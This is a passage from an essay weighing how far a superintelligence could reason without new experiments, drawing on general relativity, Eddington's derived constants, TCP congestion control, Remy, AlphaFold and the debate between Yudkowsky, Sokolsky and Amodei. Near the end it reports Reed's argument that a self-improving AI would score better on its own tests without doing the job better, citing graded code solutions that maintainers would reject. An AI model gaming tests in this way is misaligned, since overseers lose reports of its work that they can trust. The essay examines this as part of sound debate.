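These scores are good evidence that a capable system can learn an unfamiliar set of rules with fewer experiments than most people need, but not that it can learn them with none. To play without experimenting, it would have to write down all its moves after seeing only the opening screen. If two games open with the same picture, but the left button rotates an object in one and stretches it in the other, no player could know which button to press.

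The games are also easier to learn than many real systems. They are deterministic, they have fixed goals, and their designers tried to make them depend only on basic concepts that people everywhere share. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A network protocol contains many choices that don't follow from basic concepts, such as which port to use for mail.

### Models that have not read the answer

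Most of these tests use invented systems because a language model may have read about a real one. For instance, an AI system that rebuilds a well-known operating system can get thousands of arbitrary conventions right by drawing on manuals, published code and programmers' questions. Like a model's knowledge of TCP, getting these conventions right is not evidence that it inferred them.

One way to avoid this problem is to train a model only on texts written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. In one version, the Einstein test, the training texts would end at about 1911 and the model would have to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

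It is hard to keep later knowledge out of such a test. A book from 1900 may enter the training data in a later edition with a modern preface, or a catalogue may misdate an article. Researchers can look for leaks by asking the model about later events, but a model that fails to answer might still have picked up a useful phrase. The researchers' questions can also leak information. If physicists in 1911 had about a hundred open problems and a question directs the model to the one that mattered, the question supplies nearly seven bits of information. This is similar to the help the Cornell researchers gave their law-finding program.

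Success in a clean test would be strong evidence that a reasoner can go well beyond its sources without new experiments. The reasoner would still be relying on other people's experiments, because the physics literature of 1911 contained many measurements, including some that Newton's theory did not explain.

A similar test for protocols would train a model on texts written before 1973 and ask it for the IPv4 header. The model might well propose layers, a destination address and a checksum, since engineers had already built networks by then. But to get the address length right, it would have to predict a decision that nobody had made yet. The answer to Einstein's question was already a fact about the world in 1911, because gravity worked the same way then as it does now. The address length was not settled until Vint Cerf chose 32 bits to end an argument that had not begun in 1972.

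## How far reasoning has gone without experiment in science and engineering

Defenders of strong inference cite general relativity most often as an example. Einstein worked on it from 1907 to 1915 without performing any experiment on gravity, and it has passed every precise test since. The strength of the example depends on what evidence he started with and how confident anyone could reasonably have been in the theory before new measurements arrived.

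### What Einstein already had

Much of Einstein's evidence came from other people's laboratories. In 1831 Michael Faraday discovered that moving a magnet near a coil of wire produces a current. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) points out that Faraday could not have deduced this from Maxwell's equations, because they did not exist yet. Maxwell built his equations partly on Faraday's results. Einstein opened his 1905 paper on special relativity with the same example of a magnet and coil, and general relativity later extended that theory to gravity.

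In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and this became the foundation of general relativity. But the equivalence holds only if all materials fall at the same rate, which is not logically necessary. By 1890 Loránd Eötvös had used a delicate balance to check that they do, to about one part in 20 million.

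The most precise clue came from Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun shifts around the Sun by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the pull of the other planets accounts for only about 532 of them. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier noticed the discrepancy in the 1850s.

When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place on the first night they looked. He tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan close to the Sun. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) describes numerous supposed sightings of Vulcan and several eclipse expeditions that searched for it. Le Verrier's arguments for the two planets were much the same, and astronomers needed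 telescopes to learn that only Neptune existed.

Einstein's reasoning also went wrong on the way to general relativity. In 1911 he calculated that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 0.875 arcseconds, half of what general relativity predicts. In 1913 he published a version of the theory that accounted for only 18 of the 43 unexplained arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession. He kept that version for two more years, and later listed the Mercury discrepancy among his reasons for giving it up.

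Einstein's theory had at least one respectable rival, proposed by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, that was compatible with special relativity and with all objects falling at the same rate. It predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction and that gravity would not bend starlight. Without observations of Mercury or starlight, no one would have had a decisive reason to prefer Einstein's theory, although they might have found it more elegant.

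### What the 1919 eclipse added

During a total eclipse, astronomers can photograph stars close to the Sun and compare their positions with photographs taken at night months earlier or later. If the Sun bends light, the stars near it appear to shift away from it. In May 1919, one British expedition did this on the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and another at Sobral in Brazil. Einstein's finished theory predicted a shift of 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. Newton's theory, if one treats light as fast-moving particles, gives half that.

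| Telescope | Shift at the Sun's edge, in arcseconds |
|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
| Príncipe | 1.60 ± 0.31 |
| Sobral, astrograph | 0.93 or 1.52, with no stated uncertainty |

The best result was therefore higher than the half-size value by about nine times its stated uncertainty, and higher than Einstein's value by about twice that uncertainty. The astronomers rejected the astrograph's plates because the images were distorted, probably after the Sun's heat changed the telescope's focus. According to *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020), the two figures for this telescope depend on different assumptions about what caused the distortion.

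Critics have accused Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe expedition and already believed general relativity, of discarding inconvenient data. *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) finds no grounds for the charge. Frank Dyson oversaw the Sobral analysis at Greenwich, and *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) notes that he did not share Eddington's enthusiasm. When astronomers remeasured the rejected plates with modern equipment in 1979, they got a deflection of 1.55 ± 0.34 arcseconds, which is consistent with Einstein's prediction.

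The eclipse provided information that Mercury could not. Physicists compare theories of gravity using several numbers, including γ, which measures how much mass curves space, and β, which measures how far the combined gravity of several masses departs from a simple sum. Both equal 1 in general relativity. The predictions for weak gravity are:

- bending of starlight = 1.75 × (1 + γ)/2 arcseconds
- extra turning of Mercury's orbit = 43 × (2 + 2γ − β)/3 arcseconds a century

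A theory with γ = 0 and β = −1 would match Mercury's orbit exactly but bend light only half as much as general relativity does. Nobody had a serious theory with those values, but Mercury's orbit alone could not exclude one. Even the two observations together did not exclude every alternative. Will describes a theory, published by the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead in 1922, that matched both but predicted no effect of gravity on the colour of light. Reliable measurements of that effect came only in the 1960s.

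### The eight-year wait

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the history of general relativity to argue that a superintelligence could often do without experiments. It says that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, and that the eclipse result agreed precisely with the theory. It also claims that the wait held up no real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already shown careful thinkers that Einstein was right.

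Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse of May 1919, so the figure of eight years is wrong for the theory itself. Eight years is the interval from his 1911 prediction, which was half the correct size. German and American astronomers went to the Crimea to test that prediction in August 1914, but war and bad weather stopped them. If they had succeeded, they would have found about twice the shift in the stars' positions that he had predicted.

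The agreement was not precise either. The best 1919 measurement was 13 percent above the prediction, and the Príncipe one was 9 percent below. Results from later eclipses were similarly scattered. Will thinks the lack of convincing tests is part of why physicists lost interest in the theory from the 1920s until the 1960s. A shortage of experiments does seem to have delayed progress, though mostly after 1919.

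The site's main point about Mercury is stronger. Bayesian updating does not depend on whether the data or the theory came first, as long as nobody adjusted the theory to fit. General relativity contains no number that Einstein could have tuned to get 43 arcseconds. Suppose a wrong theory was equally likely to give any whole number of arcseconds from −50 to 50. It would have about a 1 in 100 chance of giving 43, so the match provides nearly seven bits of evidence for general relativity. The evidence is slightly weaker than that because Einstein had already tried another theory on Mercury. A careful reasoner could therefore have been fairly confident in general relativity in 1915, as Eddington soon was, using a measurement that astronomers had spent decades refining.

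The site also suggests preparing for both outcomes when a theory is uncertain, and says that engineers put two clocks on GPS satellites, one using Einstein's theory and one ignoring it. Engineers actually fitted a switchable correction to NTS-2, a test satellite for GPS launched in 1977. They left it off for about 20 days and found that the clock gained 442.5 parts in a trillion relative to clocks on the ground, compared with the 446.5 predicted by general relativity, then switched it on. Preparing for both outcomes is sensible when there are two possibilities, but it wouldn't work for the trillions that remain open for the strangers' network.

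### Eddington's constants

Ten years after the eclipse, Eddington began trying to derive the constants of physics by thought. One of them, the fine-structure constant, measures the strength of the electric force between particles, and physicists usually quote its inverse. As Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, recounts, Eddington calculated the inverse as

16 + ½ × 16 × (16 − 1) = 136

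Arthur Eddington's theory gave 136 for the inverse of the fine-structure constant, while experiments kept giving about 137. At first he refused to believe that the theory was at fault, then he found a reason to add exactly one. For the rest of his life he maintained that he had obtained 137 by pure deduction. The modern value is about 137.036, which is not a whole number.

He went on to calculate the masses of the electron and proton, the strength of gravity, and the number of protons and electrons in the universe, which he put at exactly 2 × 136 × 2^256, or about 3.15 × 10^79. Many of his results seem impressively close to the measurements of the time.

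| Constant | Eddington's value | Measured in the 1940s | Modern measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 137 | 137.009 | 137.036 |
| Proton's mass divided by electron's | 1,836.34 | 1,836.27 | 1,836.15 |
| Expansion rate of the universe (km/s per megaparsec) | 572 | 560 | About 70 |

The last row is the most damaging. Astronomers had underestimated the distances to other galaxies, so their expansion rate was about eight times too high, and Eddington's deduction reproduced the error. Presumably he knew roughly what answer he needed and, without intending to, kept looking for arguments until one produced it. The mass ratio has a similar history, since one of his derivations gave 1,847.6, which is more than 11 too high.

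A formula's close match to a measured value is little evidence for the formula if its author could have chosen from many others. If someone would have accepted any of 1,000 formulas, and their results are spread evenly between 100 and 200, about ten will fall within half a unit of 137. Einstein had much less freedom to choose his formula when he calculated Mercury's orbit.

Few physicists accepted Eddington's theory. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* describes a conference where Eddington assumed his audience believed he could calculate the fine-structure constant. In the long discussion that followed, they politely told him that his approach contradicted ordinary quantum mechanics and relativity. Kragh reports that 70 percent of the references in Eddington's papers on the theory were to his own work, compared with an average of about 10 percent in physics.

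Eddington also clearly stated the strong view of inference. He thought that an intelligence that knew nothing of our universe, but understood how human minds organise experience, could work out all the physics that people had learned by experiment. It would infer the existence of radium, he wrote, but not the size of the Earth. Even he did not expect pure thought to reveal facts about particular things, and the layout of a packet header is that kind of fact.

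### Whether thought experiments supply new facts

Eddington claimed to deduce physics from the way people think. The philosopher James Robert Brown makes a more modest claim, which is that a few thought experiments give us knowledge of the laws of nature that we did not get from the senses. His favourite example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies:

1. Suppose heavy bodies fall faster than light ones.
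2. Tie a light ball to a heavy one. The light ball should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy ball alone.
3. But the pair weighs more than the heavy ball, so it should also fall faster.
4. Both cannot be true, so all bodies must fall at the same speed.

Brown points out that Galileo reaches a new and correct belief about nature without using any new data. Brown thinks we sometimes grasp laws of nature directly, much as some philosophers think we grasp mathematical truths.

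John Norton, another philosopher of science, replies that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. Norton argues that once all the premises are written out, the conclusion follows by deduction or ordinary induction, and any knowledge of the world it contains was already in the premises, which come from experience. One hidden premise in Galileo's case is that a body's speed of fall depends only on its weight, which is false in air, where shape also matters.

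Galileo's argument refutes the simple rule that heavier things fall faster because they are heavier, but it doesn't rule out different rates of fall for other reasons. Two balls of equal mass but different electric charge accelerate at different rates in an electric field, and when tied together they accelerate at a rate in between, without contradiction. Gravity could have worked in a similar way, with gold and wood falling at different rates even in a vacuum. Excluding such possibilities takes an experiment like Eötvös's.

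Norton also points to pairs of thought experiments with opposite conclusions. The ancient Greek philosopher Archytas asked what would happen if someone at the edge of the universe stretched out a hand, and concluded that there could be no edge. Aristotle argued that the universe must be finite because the heavens turn once a day, which an infinite heaven could not do. If people sometimes perceive laws of nature directly, as Brown claims, they need a way to tell which of these perceptions to trust. Brown can answer that eyesight is fallible too, but people can check their eyes against touch and instruments, and the obvious check on a thought experiment is a real one. Norton's argument seems stronger. Even if Brown is right, his claim concerns laws of nature, so it would not let anyone perceive a port number.

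### Congestion collapse

Engineers who design a network know all its rules because they wrote them. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Nothing had broken, and the computers were all following TCP as their programmers understood it.

A TCP sender resends a packet if no acknowledgment arrives in time, but on a busy network the original may still be waiting in a router's queue. The extra copy lengthens the queue, which delays more acknowledgments and causes more senders to resend. Eventually the lines are full of duplicates, and the network can stay this way for as long as people keep using it.

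Van Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, investigated the problem and published a remedy in 1988. His main principle was that a connection running at full capacity should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. A sender starts with one packet in transit and roughly doubles the number with each round trip. After a loss, it halves its limit on packets in transit, then raises the limit by about one packet per round trip to find out whether the network has room for more. He also gave senders a better estimate of how long to wait before resending a packet.

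In one of his tests, the line could carry 20 kilobytes a second for a single connection. The old software achieved 7 because it wasted the rest on resending packets. With the gradual start, the connection achieved 16 over a short transfer and would have reached 19 over a full minute. In another test, four connections shared a line. Under the old rules, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets they sent were repeats, compared with 89 of 8,281 under the new rules.

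John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, foresaw the collapse. In 1984 he described the mechanism and named it "congestion collapse". He ran a private network whose slow links exposed the problem early. Still, the mechanism follows from TCP's rules and the finite speed of the lines, so a superintelligence with the specifications could probably have worked it out without seeing any network in operation.

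It would have had more trouble choosing the best numbers for the remedy. Jacobson had a reasonable argument for halving the limit after a loss, but he admitted that he had less justification for raising it by one packet per round trip, and that this increase was almost certainly too large. The right increase depends on how many people use a network and what they send, which the rules do not specify.

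### Protocols designed from a model

In 2013, Keith Winstein and Hari Balakrishnan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented Remy, a program that designs rules for congestion control from assumptions about the network. The user specifies a range of line speeds and delays, how many senders there may be and when they are active, and how to weigh speed against delay. Remy begins with a single rule that applies in every situation. It simulates many networks that fit the assumptions and adjusts the rule until the results stop improving. Then it splits the rule it used most into eight more specific ones and repeats the process. The result is a table of up to about 200 rules.

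The designs did very well in simulation compared with methods that Jacobson's successors had spent 25 years improving by hand. On a 15-megabit-per-second link with eight senders, one design achieved 1.7 times the typical throughput of Cubic, the standard method on Linux, with less than a third of the queueing delay.

Remy's designs worked well only when the network matched the assumptions behind them. One designed for a speed of exactly 15 million bits a second did best at that speed but much worse at others. A design for a tenfold range of speeds gave up a little performance but was far more robust. In 2014 Anirudh Sivaraman and colleagues found that designing for even a thousandfold range reduced performance only slightly. But performance depended heavily on how accurately the model represented the number of senders and how aggressively the other computers on the network behaved.

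Real networks were less predictable. In 2018 Francis Yan and colleagues ran more than a dozen congestion-control methods, including one generated by Remy, over real Internet connections in several countries. The best method varied from one connection to another. In a related study published in 2020, they streamed 38.6 years of video to more than 60,000 people and randomly assigned each session a method for choosing picture quality. Sophisticated methods that had done well in simulators had difficulty beating a simple rule based on how much video was waiting to play. The researchers then trained a new method on data from the streaming service itself, and it did better than the others.

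Remy did what its users asked very well, so none of this counts against its reasoning, but the model it reasoned from left things out. A superintelligence might write a better model, but it would need some source of information about how the Internet's users and equipment behave.

### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the most common modern example of computation replacing laboratory work. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. For decades, biologists had found these shapes mainly by growing crystals of a protein and studying how the crystals scatter X-rays. According to Duraisamy, one such experiment can take months and cost thousands of dollars.

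DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, on about 170,000 of these measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which researchers had been contributing since 1971. The archive's managers have estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, or some $17 billion for the whole set. AlphaFold made experiments unnecessary for many proteins because DeepMind could use the results of experiments on other proteins.

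AlphaFold also relies on evidence from how related proteins have evolved. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match. Biologists have read the sequences of many related proteins from different species, and positions that tend to change together are probably close to each other. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. A reasoner would want this kind of indirect evidence. The sequences reflect which mutations survived in nature, and nobody had been able to extract all the information from them.

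Design programs need much less data when the laws are well known. Mario Krenn describes programs that search for new experiments in quantum physics (Krenn and Champion 2026, in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*). They found arrangements of equipment that no human physicist had found, and researchers have since built many of them in the laboratory. One arrangement from 2017 produced entangled photons in a new way. People usually need weeks to understand why such a design works. But these programs start from the established theory of light, which physicists got from earlier experiments, and they search for any arrangement that works. Their task is therefore closer to designing a working equivalent of somebody else's network than to identifying that network.

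### How many experiments intelligence could save

The current dispute is mostly about speed. Hardly anyone in it denies that a superintelligence would need some data, but people disagree about how long it would have to wait for them. Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, challenges Yudkowsky's expectation that a superintelligence could quickly build radically new technology without much trial and error. He accepts that people sometimes build things fast. Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But that work rested on decades of research, and he thinks genuinely new technologies are a better comparison:

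- aeroplanes, 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production;
- vaccines based on messenger RNA, 36 years from the first synthesis;
- submarines, 63 years from a working prototype to the first sinking of a warship;
- the atomic bomb, 40 years from Einstein's first paper on relativity.

From these he concludes that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years to become independent of human labour, because people would have to carry out its experiments.

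Readers raised good objections to the list. One pointed out that some 200,000 aeroplanes served in the First World War, about 15 years into the 27 he gives for aeroplanes. Another said that nobody was working seriously on submarines for much of the 63 years he gives for them. The bomb is an even worse example, because physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938 and exploded a bomb six and a half years later, so nobody was developing one for most of his 40 years. But that discovery came from an experiment whose result surprised the people who performed it, so the example still gives some support to his view that thinking was not enough.

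Sokolsky also argues that AlphaFold has not removed the need for laboratory work, because it gives only one shape per protein and cannot handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that attach to them. Later versions can handle both, though with errors, and they too learned from measured structures. His critics add that a designer can choose parts that are easy to predict. One of them suggests that if the strength of a chemical bond varies by 5 percent for complicated reasons, the designer can apply 10 percent more energy than necessary. This is ordinary engineering practice, but someone has to know how large the variation is to choose a sufficient margin.

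Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks even faster progress may be possible, but he is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one, because cells take time to grow and scientists often need the result of one experiment to design the next. He also thinks more intelligence sometimes doesn't help at all. For example, particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but lack the data to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator.

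*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the effect of such delays with a shopping trip. If two hours of a three-hour trip are on horseback, a car ten times as fast cuts the total to 72 minutes, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's tenfold acceleration is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than a tenth of the time biology now takes.

Whether that is realistic depends on how much of the waiting better thinking can remove. There are several reasons to expect it to remove a lot, the first being that people underuse the data they have. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. It took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others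 described poor blood flow in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers cold and painful. No paper connected the two. He proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing any laboratory work, and a small clinical trial later supported him.

Better experimental design can also reduce the waiting. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals ruins a reaction. Testing them one by one could take 1,023 tests. A chemist could number them in binary, from 0000000000 to 1111111111, and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each mixture that fails shows that the harmful chemical has a 1 in that position, and each that works shows a 0, so the ten results together give its number. All ten tests can run at the same time, so finding the chemical takes only as long as a single test.

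Stronger effects also save time. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would spend less time proving that they worked. It would still have to wait to see whether they caused harm after ten years, unless it found an earlier sign of the harm.

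*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress than Amodei does because human failings, institutions and laws are greater obstacles than he allows. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks the obstacles are smaller than Amodei suggests, since humanlike robots could run experiments at least ten times as fast as an AI that has to work through people. Neither offers much evidence of how large these effects would be.

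Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a lack of data is a more basic problem than slow experiments. He says AI systems become good at what they can practise, and the data needed for most jobs do not exist. The Internet contains a huge amount of code, but only commentary on how to negotiate or run a company. He compares learning such jobs from text to learning chess from commentary instead of games. He argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at its own tests, but its scores would not show whether it was getting better at the job. He cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on a popular programming test.

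A program that knows the rules of chess can generate its own games, which weakens the comparison with chess. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, four months after Reed's essay, also suggest that a system can learn unfamiliar tasks from very little practice. But the ARC-AGI-3 games respond immediately and the player can see when it has won a level, whereas Reed's argument is about tasks where nothing in the data centre can give that feedback.

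His best argument is that some of the missing data cannot exist until somebody acts. He borrows it from economists such as Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. A company finds out what customers will pay for a new product by launching it, because many of them have no opinion until they see it. A superintelligence could forecast their reaction from their past purchases, perhaps very well, but it could not look the reaction up in existing records.
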